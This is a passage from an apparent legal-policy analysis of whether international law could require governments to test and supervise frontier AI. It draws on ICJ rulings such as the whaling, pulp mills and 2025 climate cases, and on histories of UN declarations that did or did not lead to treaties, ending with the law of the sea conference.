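The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) shows how much depends on the agreement of the state concerned. The parties to the 1946 whaling convention meet in a commission, which has set zero catch limits for commercial whaling since the 1980s. But Article VIII allows a government to let its nationals kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". From 2005 Japan issued permits for a programme that aimed to take about 850 minke whales a year in the Southern Ocean, and Australia sued.

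Australia argued that the exception covered killing only when researchers had no non-lethal method available. The convention contains no such condition, so Australia cited resolutions of the commission and called them subsequent agreements. In 1986 the parties had recommended, by consensus, that governments take into account whether non-lethal research was feasible. A 1995 resolution recommended allowing killing only in exceptional circumstances, but it was not adopted by consensus. Japan answered that all such resolutions were recommendations, and that it had not supported some of them.

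The Court sided with Japan on this point. Many of the resolutions, including the stronger text Australia relied on, had passed without Japan's support, so they could not show an agreement between the parties. The consensus resolutions could help with interpretation, but in them the parties had only asked governments to consider non-lethal methods. Anyone relying on the UN's AI texts is likely to have the same difficulty with weak wording, since governments adopted the passage on testing without a vote after filling it with qualifiers.

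The commission's nonbinding recommendations still affected the ruling. The Court held that parties had a duty to cooperate with the commission, and so should give due regard to its recommendations. The judges found little evidence that Japan had studied whether other methods could replace killing, and they counted this against the programme. They also refused to let the government issuing the permits decide for itself what counted as research, holding that this "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". By twelve votes to four, they ruled that the permits fell outside the exception.

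Greenwood, one of the twelve, put the general point more favourably to resolutions in *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood*. In his view, when a treaty creates a body in which all the parties sit, the body's resolutions form part of the parties' later practice and can help in interpreting the treaty, even though a bare majority can adopt a recommendation. This is compatible with the judgment, because a resolution can help a judge interpret a treaty without proving that all the parties agreed.

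### Duties of care and the standards that fill them

Outside standards can change what other duties require even without further agreement between the parties. A state that owes due diligence must take reasonable measures to prevent harm, but it need not guarantee that none occurs. Which measures are reasonable depends on current knowledge and on what careful governments and companies already do, so the duty can become stricter while its wording stays the same.

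The best-established duty of this type concerns harm across borders. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for a private smelter whose fumes had damaged farmland in Washington State. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. Argentina had sued Uruguay for authorising two mills on their shared river, one of them built and run by a Finnish company.

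The judges used nonbinding material to decide whether Uruguay had been careful enough. They checked the mill's technology against a European Union reference document on the best available techniques for making pulp, though neither country belongs to the EU. They also held that the two states had to take account of nonbinding UN guidelines on environmental impact assessment. But the guidelines did little to help Argentina's case because they set no minimum contents for an assessment, so Uruguay had to assess the risk in advance but was largely free to decide how.

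Argentina failed to prove that the working mill had polluted the river unlawfully. It won on procedure because Uruguay had not informed the joint river commission before authorising the mills. The Court held that declaring this breach was sufficient redress and ordered no compensation.

### The climate opinion of July 2025

The Court took this approach much further in its advisory opinion on climate change. Law students from Pacific island countries proposed asking for the opinion, the government of Vanuatu took up the idea, and the General Assembly made the request in March 2023 in a text adopted by consensus. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025, in an opinion reproduced as the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

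The Court first used consensus decisions to interpret a treaty. The 2015 Paris Agreement set a goal of holding warming "well below 2°C" and pursuing efforts toward 1.5°C. In Glasgow in 2021, the parties resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, and they repeated this two years later. The Court held that these decisions were subsequent agreements on how to interpret the treaty, and that 1.5°C was now the "agreed primary temperature goal". A sceptic could reply that "pursue efforts" was already in the treaty, so the judges drew a large conclusion from a small change of emphasis.

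The 1.5°C goal then limited what governments could do. Each party to the Paris Agreement must submit a national climate plan. The Court held that every plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and that the plans together must be capable of meeting the goal, rejecting some states' argument that they alone decided what to put in their plans. Neither conference decision was binding on its own, but both helped narrow the discretion these states believed the treaty had left them.

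The opinion also covers the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm, which applies even to states outside the climate treaties. The judges treated reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, as the best available science and based the standard of care mainly on them. They called the standard "stringent" because the danger is well established. The Court added that the standards that inform due diligence "may arise from binding and non-binding norms", including some conference decisions and recommended technical practices.

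This duty affects private companies through their governments. A state is not automatically responsible for what an oil company emits, but it is responsible if it fails to regulate the company with due care.

Several governments had contested these steps. Some argued that the duty covered only direct harm from one country to another, such as river pollution. The Court answered that its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons had already extended the duty to areas beyond national control. Others argued that the climate treaties were a balanced bargain that displaced the general rules. The Court found no conflict between the treaties and the general rules, and no sign that the parties had meant to exclude those rules. IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* (2025) attributes the argument about the treaties to some high-emitting countries and calls its rejection crucial.

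The dispute continued in the Assembly, which adopted resolution 80/259 on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Vanuatu had drafted the resolution with other countries to support the opinion. AllAfrica (2026), carrying a UN News report, lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen, and mentions several proposed amendments. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that the United States had pressed Vanuatu to withdraw the text.

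No state forced a vote on the request for the Court's opinion in 2023, but 36 states voted against the follow-up resolution or abstained once they knew the Court's answer. Letting the request through without objection had committed them to very little. The opinion remains advisory after the vote, and the Court was describing duties that it considered already in force. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* predicts that the resolution will be a reference point in future lawsuits. National judges had begun using the opinion before the vote. Internazionale cites a ruling that the Dutch government was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island under Dutch rule.

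### Human rights treaties read with resolution 78/265

The climate opinion also contains a close precedent for using an Assembly resolution to interpret human rights treaties. In July 2022 the Assembly recognised a human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, by 161 votes to none with 8 abstentions. The Court called the resolution evidence that states accept this right, and noted that more than a hundred countries had written some version of it into their constitutions or laws. It concluded that the right is "inherent in the enjoyment of other human rights", because a state can hardly protect life and health if it lets the environment collapse.

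A lawyer could make a similar argument about AI from the human rights passages of resolution 78/265, including the call to stop using systems that pose undue risks. The lawyer would say that a government cannot protect life or privacy while ignoring such systems, so its existing duties require it to control those systems.

The argument works well against a government that denies that human rights law applies to AI, since no state objected when the Assembly affirmed that people's rights need protection in that context too. It is much weaker as proof that a government must require testing. The 2022 resolution recognised a right explicitly, and many national laws already supported that right. The passage on testing has neither advantage, and after the whaling case a court would probably treat it as, at most, something to consider.

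Resolution 78/265 does not fit the formal rules on subsequent agreements either. The Commission's conclusion 11 excludes states acting as members of an international organisation's organ, and the General Assembly is such an organ. Its members also differ from the parties to a given human rights treaty. China, for example, is not a party to the covenant on civil and political rights. The resolution could be used more directly to interpret the UN Charter, to which every member is a party, because the Commission accepts that an organisation's practice can help to interpret its founding treaty. But the Charter's human rights clauses are so general that a testing duty would be hard to derive from them.

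A likelier channel is the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant. In 2018 it stated that the right to life covers reasonably foreseeable threats, and that states must regulate companies on their territory whose activities directly and foreseeably endanger lives abroad. If the Committee applied this to AI developers, it could cite resolution 78/265 as evidence of what governments already accept. The Committee's statements do not bind states, and under conclusion 13 a government's silence may not be presumed to mean acceptance. The United States, which has ratified the covenant, has long denied that the covenant protects people outside American territory.

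### Supervising a frontier developer

Suppose a company's tests suggest that its new model could help a user make a dangerous virus. The company's home government has no law on such releases and does not ask about the results. The company publishes the model, and someone in another country uses it to start an outbreak. The injured state would not need to show that the company acted on the government's behalf, because its complaint would be that the government failed to take reasonable care.

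The elements of care that the Court listed in 2025 transfer to this case fairly easily.

| Element of due diligence | Possible meaning for frontier AI | Where the details could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for private operators, with enforcement | A law on dangerous models and an agency able to stop a release | The EU's AI Act and other national laws |
| Current scientific knowledge | Finding out what the newest models can do | Reports of the UN's scientific panel; published test results |
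| International standards, including nonbinding ones | Considering tests and safeguards before release | Resolution 78/265; UNESCO's Recommendation |
| Assessment of risk in advance | Testing for dangerous abilities | The usual practice of leading developers |
| Precaution | Acting on plausible signs of danger without waiting for proof | Early warnings from researchers and government institutes |
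| Notice to other states | Warning governments whose people a release could endanger | No UN text on AI sets out a procedure |

Corporate testing matters much more here than in an argument about custom, where it does not count as practice. A judge who asks what a careful government would require can look at what responsible companies already do, as the Court did with pulp-making technology. If most leading developers test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, a government that lets one of them skip the test has to explain why. The Court also expects states to use readily available technology against a risk, and expects more of states with more resources. Both expectations would demand a lot of the United States and China. The words "where appropriate" would give states less discretion than they do in resolution 78/265, because the Court wants judges to decide objectively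 what due diligence requires.

The standard also rises with the probability and severity of the harm, so a small chance of a pandemic could require more care than a large chance of minor damage. The Court adopted an earlier ruling by the law of the sea tribunal that a state faced with plausible but uncertain dangers would fail in its duty "if it disregarded those risks". If the UN panel found that certain models give real help to weapon makers, a state could find it very hard to defend ignoring the risk.

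The AI panel has less authority than the IPCC, however. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so they can hardly dispute them in court afterwards. Resolution 79/325 does not provide for such approval of the AI panel's reports, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. A judge could still treat the panel's reports as expert evidence, but the defending state could bring its own experts.

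### Does the duty extend to AI?

Everything in the table depends on whether the duty of prevention covers harm from AI. The Court's recent cases concern the environment, but supporters of a wider duty can cite *Corfu Channel* (1949), which arose after mines in Albanian waters killed more than forty British sailors. The Court held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. On its face this could cover a government that knows a company on its territory is about to release a dangerous model.

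States have already disagreed over a similar extension to cyberattacks. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, and the Assembly endorsed the group's report by consensus. Germany and the Netherlands hold that states also have a binding duty of due diligence. The United Kingdom argued in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule, because states had described the norm as nonbinding. A nonbinding text can therefore become evidence against the binding duty its supporters hoped to build on it, and a government could cite resolution 78/265 in the same way to argue against a binding duty to test AI systems.

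The case for a duty is strongest for physical harm such as a released pathogen, which affects people across a border much as fumes or polluted water do. The Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover harm to persons, property and the environment, but only where an activity causes it through physical consequences. The case is weaker for cyberattacks, and weaker still for lost jobs or misleading political messages, where earlier rulings on prevention offer little help.

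### Tracing the harm and finding a court

Even if the duty applies, harm from AI is hard to trace. In the climate opinion, the Court could point to data on each country's emissions but still required proof in every case that a particular state's breach had caused particular damage. Compensation requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and the damage. In the virus example, the attacker's own decision comes between the release and the deaths. The attacker may also have used several models, or might have learned the same things from a textbook. The company probably holds the records that would settle this, but there may be none if users downloaded the model onto their own computers.

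The Court stated in 2025 that a state can be responsible for a breach "whether the act causes harm or not". That helps with claims about an untested model that has hurt nobody so far, but the Court also held, in a 2007 case on the Bosnian genocide, that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. Claims that a state failed to follow a procedure, such as assessing a risk or warning a neighbour, are therefore safer than claims that it failed to prevent an outcome. In the pulp mill case, the Court found breaches of procedural duties but not of substantive ones.

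A claimant also needs a court with jurisdiction, and there is usually none for claims against the United States or China. The climate opinion treated climate duties as owed to all states, so a country can complain of a breach without having suffered damage itself. But the Court held in a 1995 case about East Timor that it still needs the defendant's consent, even when a duty is owed to everyone. A state can also limit or withdraw its consent after losing a case, as Japan did after its defeat over whaling. In 2015 it excluded disputes over living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and in 2019 it left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

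The Assembly could instead ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI, which needs no state's consent. Article 96 of the Charter lets it put "any legal question" to the Court, so the American complaint that AI lies outside the UN's competence probably would not prevent a request. The judges would have much less to rely on than they had in 2025, because there is no worldwide AI treaty whose parties have met and agreed on a numerical limit, and the science is younger and more disputed. They could say whether existing duties of care extend to AI developers, but they would struggle to say how much testing is enough.

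## When declarations have led to treaties, and when they have not

Without waiting for a court, governments could agree on a treaty that says how much testing of AI is enough and includes the numbers, deadlines and inspection rules that judges hesitate to invent. Several well-known treaties grew out of nonbinding UN texts much like resolution 78/265. Many other such texts led to no treaty, including some that no government had opposed.

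### How a declaration against torture became a convention

The Convention against Torture went through every stage that a UN text on AI would have to. Danelius, a Swedish jurist who helped write it, traces its history in *Convention against Torture*. In September 1975 a UN congress on crime approved a draft declaration against torture, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote that December. On the same day the Assembly asked the Commission on Human Rights, a body of government delegates, to study what should follow.

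Two years later the Assembly gave the Commission a negotiating mandate, instructing it to draft a treaty "in the light of the principles embodied in the Declaration". Sweden supplied a draft, and a working group went through it every year from 1978 to 1984.

The negotiators of the Convention against Torture kept the principle of the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Protection of All Persons from Being Subjected to Torture* (1975) but rewrote its definition of torture, which they found too imprecise. The declaration covers severe pain that a public official inflicts or instigates for purposes such as obtaining a confession. The convention also covers pain inflicted with an official's consent or acquiescence, so it applies to a police chief who stands aside while a militia beats someone. Many of the convention's enforcement provisions were also new. States must prosecute or extradite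 a suspect found on their territory, even if the torture happened abroad, and a committee of experts examines their reports.

By early 1984 only two articles remained unresolved, both about the committee's powers. Governments settled the harder one by letting any state opt out of investigations that the committee starts itself. The Assembly then adopted the convention without a vote and opened it for signature. It entered into force in June 1987, eleven and a half years after the declaration, once 20 states had ratified it.

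### Space: two rivals with the same fear

The space treaty took much less time. Kolosov (1997), a Moscow law professor, recounts that the Soviet Union submitted a draft declaration to the UN's space committee in June 1962 and that most of it survived into the final text. The final text left out two Soviet demands, a ban on spy satellites and a rule reserving space for governments. The United States had just authorised a private satellite company, and the compromise let companies into space if a state provided "authorization and continuing supervision" of their activities.

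The UN's record lists the General Assembly's *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963) as adopted without a vote. In the preamble to *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* (United Nations, 1967), however, states described it as "adopted unanimously".

No treaty followed at once. According to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, the committee spent the next two years on liability for damage and on astronauts in distress, until the Assembly asked it in December 1965 to consider a general agreement. President Johnson and the Soviet government each proposed a treaty in May 1966 and submitted a draft in June. The Assembly approved the treaty in December without opposition. The US Senate consented to ratification by 88 votes to none, and the treaty was in force by October 1967.

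The treaty repeats almost word for word the declaration's ban on claiming territory in space and its duty to authorise and supervise companies. The treaty's ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit came from a separate Assembly resolution of October 1963, which the two powers had also backed.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union expected to gain much from owning the Moon or putting bombs in orbit, but each worried that the other might try. Each could also track the other's launches. The Outer Space Treaty's duty to supervise companies is the closest precedent in treaty law for a duty to supervise frontier AI developers, since it makes governments answer for private activity in a dangerous new field. But governments accepted it when hardly any company could reach space, so it burdened them very little. A similar duty for AI would apply to some of the most valuable companies in the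 world.

### Human rights: a treaty planned from the beginning

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none. The Soviet Union and five other communist-led members abstained, as did Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The drafters had already planned a treaty to accompany the declaration, and the Assembly told them the same day to keep working on it.

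UN members took 18 years to agree on treaties based on the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Western governments cared most about civil and political rights, which courts can enforce, while the Soviet bloc stressed rights to work, housing and health care. In 1952 the General Assembly decided to split the planned treaty into two covenants. It adopted both in December 1966 without a negative vote, and they entered into force in 1976, after 35 states had ratified each.

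When negotiators turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into treaties, they dropped its right to own property, on which they could not agree, and added the right of peoples to self-determination, which newly independent countries wanted. A government that likes a phrase in resolution 78/265 therefore has no guarantee that a treaty based on the resolution would keep it.

### Chernobyl: five months

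After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear power, brought experts together to prepare for future accidents. They produced voluntary guidelines in 1984 on helping another country after an accident, and in 1985 on warning neighbouring countries about a release of radiation that might cross a border.

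A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That summer, government experts drafted two treaties in about four weeks, using the guidelines as a starting point. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September, and the treaty on early notification entered into force a month later.

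The negotiators could work that fast partly because they attempted little. A government must give notice of an accident that could be "of radiological safety significance" for another state, but the treaty sets no numerical threshold for this. Neither treaty requires anyone to run a reactor safely. Governments didn't adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on states reviewing each other's reports.

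### Chemicals: a voluntary system that already worked

The Rotterdam Convention began as an administrative procedure. In 1989 the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Environment Programme added "prior informed consent" to their voluntary codes on chemicals. If governments had banned a pesticide as dangerous, each importing country could state whether it would still accept shipments, and exporting countries were expected to respect its decision. About 150 countries eventually took part.

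At the 1992 Rio summit, governments aimed to make the prior informed consent procedure for trade in hazardous chemicals binding by 2000. The FAO and UNEP issued negotiating mandates in 1994 and 1995, and the Rotterdam Convention opened for signature in September 1998. It entered into force in 2004.

By then officials had several years' experience with the forms, the deadlines and the countries that never replied. The subject was also concrete, since the convention initially covered 27 named chemicals and customs papers record what is shipped. But members can add a chemical only by consensus, and a handful of countries have used this to keep chrysotile asbestos off the list since 2006. The United States signed the convention but has never ratified it. The procedure still operates because the importing countries, which need the warnings, and many other exporters have joined.

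### Forests and cloning: two ways to stall

The Rio summit called for a chemicals treaty but failed to produce a treaty on forests. The G7 group of rich democracies had asked for a forest convention in 1990, but Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused to accept outside limits on their forests, particularly from countries that had cleared much of their own long ago. The governments at Rio instead adopted by consensus a text whose title begins "Non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles".

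Talks then moved from one UN forum to another. In 2000, governments agreed to consider within five years whether to recommend a mandate for a legal framework. They missed that deadline, and in 2007 the General Assembly adopted another voluntary instrument instead. There is still no global forest treaty 34 years after Rio.

The cloning declaration instead began as a proposed treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human beings to produce babies, a practice almost no government defended. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain, Belgium, China and others allowed or wanted to allow. In 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the decision. In March 2005 the Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity",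 by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

The governments that lost the vote said they would not follow the result. Nearly all governments agreed on banning cloned babies, but the proposed ban failed because it was tied to a question that divided them. An AI treaty could fail the same way if its sponsors attached, say, rules on political content or chip exports to a duty to test AI models for biological weapons risks.

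### Cyberspace: eleven voluntary norms, eleven years on

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one, states should not let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. Under another, they should not damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, that another country's public depends on. The UN General Assembly endorsed the norms that December, and governments have reaffirmed them several times since, but they remain voluntary.

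A UN working group on cybersecurity finished in July 2025 with a report that softened its language on additional norms, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. Its successor, the Global Mechanism, is the UN's first permanent forum on the subject and makes decisions by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. At its opening session in March 2026, delegates couldn't agree on an agenda or on who would appoint the leaders of the working groups. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that there was broad support for carrying out the existing norms and that only China gave equal weight to developing them further.

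Delegates settled the agenda in time for the first full meeting, from 20 to 24 July, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. One agenda item covers the possible "future elaboration of additional legally binding obligations", if appropriate.

The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, shows how far apart governments are on making norms binding. Cuba called the norms "an intermediary step" and asked for a binding instrument with permanent monitoring, noting that attacks increase every year. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information security association, reports that Russia also pressed for binding agreements. Portugal replied that states had designed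 the forum more to carry out the norms than to discuss "even more binding instruments". Ukraine observed that the UN Charter is binding and Russia has broken it anyway.

Ukraine is right that a binding rule does not guarantee compliance, but its argument is weaker as a case against treaties in general, because the Charter still gives other states a legal basis for sanctions and lawsuits. Small states raised more practical objections. Kiribati said it could not spare the delegates or the years for a renegotiation. Tonga, speaking for Pacific states, cautioned the next day against rushing into new binding duties before governments had the lawyers to apply existing law, according to the United Nations transcript.

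The norms are not fully in use. *From launch to delivery*, an analysis by the European think tank interface, attributes this to a lack of capacity, continuing disagreements and geopolitical tension. According to Global Partners Digital (2026), the forum works in five-year cycles that end in a review conference, so a treaty mandate could be delayed until the next decade even if opposition softened.

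Over the same period, the same governments did conclude a treaty on cybercrime. Russia proposed it, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin drafting it despite opposition from the United States and the EU. The opponents joined the talks to limit the damage, and the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024. The convention deals mainly with criminals, whereas the 2015 norms limit what intelligence agencies and armed forces may do, and governments are much slower to bind themselves on that.

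### What separates the cases

The table gives the record for each case. Years run from the adoption of the nonbinding text to the adoption of the treaty.

| Nonbinding text | How it passed | Treaty | Years | What moved or blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, 1948 | 48–0–8 | Two covenants, 1966 | 18 | A treaty planned from the start; slowed by the Cold War |
| Space principles, 1963 | No vote | Outer Space Treaty, approved 1966, signed 1967 | 3 | Agreement between Washington and Moscow |
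| Torture declaration, 1975 | No vote | Convention against Torture, 1984 | 9 | A mandate in 1977 and a Swedish draft |
| Nuclear accident guidelines, 1984–85 | Published by the IAEA, no vote | Notification and assistance conventions, 1986 | About 2 | Chernobyl |
| Consent procedure for chemicals, 1989 | Consensus in two UN bodies | Rotterdam Convention, 1998 | 9 | A working procedure and a deadline set at Rio |
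| Forest principles, 1992 | Consensus | None | 34 so far | Dispute over control of national resources |
| Cloning declaration, 2005 | 84–34–37 | None | 21 so far | An agreed ban tied to a disputed one |
| Cyber norms, 2015 | No vote | None | 11 so far | Rival powers; attacks that are hard to trace |

Whether a declaration was adopted by consensus does not predict whether it leads to a treaty. The forest principles and the cyber norms were adopted by consensus but have not become treaties, while the Universal Declaration of Human Rights led to treaties despite eight abstentions. Governments agreed to the forest principles because the text was not binding, so their consensus could not also be a step toward a treaty.

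Agreement among the states that control the activity better explains whether a declaration leads to a treaty. A space treaty in 1967 would have been pointless without the United States and the Soviet Union. But the chemicals case shows that a treaty can do without one large exporter if other members can carry out its main task. The space case is the better guide for frontier AI because so few countries can build the most capable models.

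Every treaty in the table also had a negotiating mandate, and the three stalled texts never got one. This is limited evidence that mandates help produce treaties, because a mandate is itself a sign that governments want a treaty. A mandate can still have its own effect, as it did for cybercrime, where governments that had voted against the talks joined them so as not to leave the drafting to others.

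A shock is neither necessary nor sufficient for a treaty. Chernobyl led to two treaties within months, but Three Mile Island had led only to guidelines. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks disrupted British hospitals and shipping worldwide, and no treaty followed. No government had wanted the Chernobyl accident, whereas Western governments blamed North Korea and Russia for the 2017 attacks, and a treaty would have required such states to give up a weapon.

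Precise wording can come later, as with the definition of torture. Verification is decisive when a country can gain at others' expense by cheating. Governments adopted the torture convention although abuse in a police cell is easy to hide, because a country doesn't lose a competitive advantage when its neighbour breaks a promise not to torture. Being able to verify compliance also doesn't guarantee a treaty, since satellites can monitor forests every day and governments still haven't adopted a forest treaty. But verification is decisive for weapons in orbit, and it would be for an AI testing duty, because a country that secretly skipped the tests could release its models sooner.

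### The cases people remember

Declarations that became treaties are better known than those that did not, so a list like this one exaggerates how often it happens. Space law gives a fairer sample, because one committee kept producing texts on the same subject. Of the five General Assembly texts listed in ESA's *Declarations and Legal Principles*, only the 1963 principles became a treaty. The other four cover satellite broadcasting (1982), remote sensing (1986), nuclear power in space (1992) and sharing the benefits of space with developing countries (1996).

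The one-in-five rate should not be applied to AI, but it is less encouraging than five out of eight. Even one in five may overstate how often declarations lead to treaties, because the General Assembly adopts hundreds of resolutions a year and nobody studies the forgotten ones.

Even when a treaty followed a declaration, the declaration may not have caused it. The governments that wrote the Universal Declaration already wanted a treaty and might have negotiated one without the declaration. The nuclear guidelines are better evidence that a nonbinding text can help, because governments were not planning a treaty in early 1986 and the guidelines saved them time when they suddenly wanted one.

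### The AI texts on the same conditions

| Condition | UN AI texts in December 2026 | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among capable powers | Not met; present in part in 2024 | Cyber norms |
| A shock | None comparable | Nuclear guidelines before April 1986 |
| Precise wording | Not met | Torture declaration |
| Verifiability | Partly met: computing power is countable, safety is not | Chemicals, for the countable part |
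| Mandate to negotiate | None | Forest principles |

In 2024 the United States and China each supported the other's resolution on AI, the closest AI diplomacy has come to the space talks of 1963. Since then the United States has rejected a UN role. China wants more rules, at least in the cyber forum, where its delegate called in July 2026 for new norms and, in the interpreter's English, for "a barrier for the frontier AI models". The delegate was proposing voluntary norms of state behaviour and did not explain what the barrier would be, so its relevance to safety is unclear.

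Even supporters of a treaty disagree widely on its wording. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any threshold would also need regular revision, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Two researchers suggested updating it as often as every couple of months. A treaty that depends on national ratification could not do this unless its members delegated the job.

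Computation has one large advantage as a basis for a treaty. Inspectors could detect and count it because it runs on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. But a computation threshold only identifies the models that need checking. Scholefield and colleagues stress that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. They cite the British government's AI institute, which said its tests could not certify a system as safe. So a treaty that required states to allow only safe models would have no agreed test for a breach.

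The treaties that succeeded on dangerous technologies mostly avoided this problem by prescribing steps. They require governments to supervise their space companies, warn neighbours of a radioactive release, or respect an importing country's decision about a pesticide. None of these duties requires states to agree on how safe is safe enough. An AI treaty could require governments to make developers run certain tests, report the results and give notice of serious incidents. States could check that a test had taken place even if experts disagreed about what it proved.

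Of these steps, incident notification is the one governments would be most likely to want after an AI disaster. The UN has no equivalent of the 1985 guidelines for AI that they could start from. Drafting one now, with a list of reportable events and contact points in each country, would not require a treaty mandate and would probably help a later treaty more than another resolution on principles.

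Scholefield and colleagues also describe a middle course, the framework convention, in which states first accept general duties and then add detailed protocols. Climate law developed this way. Other researchers they cite think competition between the United States and China rules out any treaty in the near future, and recommend nonbinding agreements that could prepare for one. The torture and chemicals cases support that advice where governments kept working toward a binding text. The cyber norms show the risk of this approach, because opponents of a treaty can point to the existing norms as the reason not to negotiate.

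No UN body has a mandate to draft a treaty on AI. The common understandings due from the second Dialogue in 2027 will be nonbinding, and states have not committed themselves to treaty talks when they review the Global Digital Compact. The Russian AI draft of November 2026 won 79 votes, as many as the cybercrime mandate did in 2019, but neither Kommersant nor EconoTimes reports any call in it for a treaty. A majority could add one in a later year without consensus. Large majorities do not guarantee a treaty, though. The vote reported in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* has not yet led to one. The Assembly's 1970 declaration on the seabed did, and the treaty's members then had to decide what to do when the United States stayed out.

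## The law of the sea conference: consensus, a final vote and a missing power

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, asked the General Assembly to consider who should control the deep ocean floor. Mining companies had become interested in manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal ore that lie on the seabed several kilometres down. Only a few rich countries could hope to collect them. The Assembly responded with a declaration in December 1970, and the negotiations that followed are the fullest test so far of whether consensus can produce binding law.

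The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) called the seabed beyond national limits, and its minerals, "the common heritage of mankind". Under the declaration, no state could claim sovereignty there, and a regime to be set up by treaty would govern mining. The Assembly adopted the text by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, mostly from the Soviet Union and its allies.

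It helped that nobody had defined the phrase. Many developing countries took it to mean that humanity owned the nodules jointly and should share the profits. The United States voted yes, but Congress recorded in a 1980 mining law that the country had expected a later treaty to define the principle. The Assembly also left the area vague, affirming that it existed but calling its precise limits "yet to be determined". A year before that vote, the Assembly had asked states not to mine the deep seabed until a regime was in place. That request had an immediate cost for countries with mining companies, and it passed by only 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions.

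### Rules for putting off a vote

Two earlier conferences, in 1958 and 1960, had failed to settle how far a country's territorial sea extends from its coast. In 1960 the leading proposal fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed. When a third conference opened in December 1973, developing countries had enough votes to pass almost anything, and the maritime powers worried about being outvoted on questions that mattered to their navies.

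The month before, the Assembly had proposed a compromise known as the gentleman's agreement. According to the United Nations' *13th plenary meeting* (1973), delegates were to do all they could to settle questions of substance "by way of consensus", and were not to vote on them until they had exhausted those efforts. From the start, delegations interpreted the agreement differently. The American delegate said that voting must be only a last resort. The Kenyan delegate said that the agreement did not mean unanimity on every point, and the Jamaican delegate wanted the full text in the record so that nobody would give consensus undue weight.

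The delegates could not agree on rules of procedure at that session. They set a deadline of 27 June 1974, after which a simple majority could decide the rules. The president, H. S. Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, expected the deadline to push them toward consensus, and that June the conference adopted its rules without a vote.

The rules allowed voting but made it slow. Before voting on a question of substance, the conference had to decide that it had exhausted all efforts at agreement. That decision required two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of all the states at the session. The president could also postpone a first vote for up to ten days, and had to do so if fifteen delegations asked.

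Tommy Koh of Singapore, who became president in 1981, used this cooling-off period in April 1982, when delegations had tabled 30 amendments. According to the United Nations record, the conference put off voting on them for eight days. Koh then appealed to the sponsors not to press for votes, because a divisive amendment could end the hope of consensus. Several agreed, and the conference adopted none of the few amendments that went to a vote.

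### One draft and one bargain

The conference began without a draft treaty, with a long list of issues and rival proposals on most of them. In 1975 it asked the chair of each of its three main committees to write a single negotiating text. The United Nations (2014) explains that the chairs had no instructions on substance, so they could choose among the proposals or write their own wording.

Until then, a delegation could keep its own proposal under discussion indefinitely, but now it had to persuade others to change an existing text. From 1977 the president and the committee chairs agreed to revise the combined draft only where a change had widespread and substantial support. *Negotiating by Consensus*, Buzan's 1981 study of these methods, calls the conference a "major international experiment in decision making by consensus".

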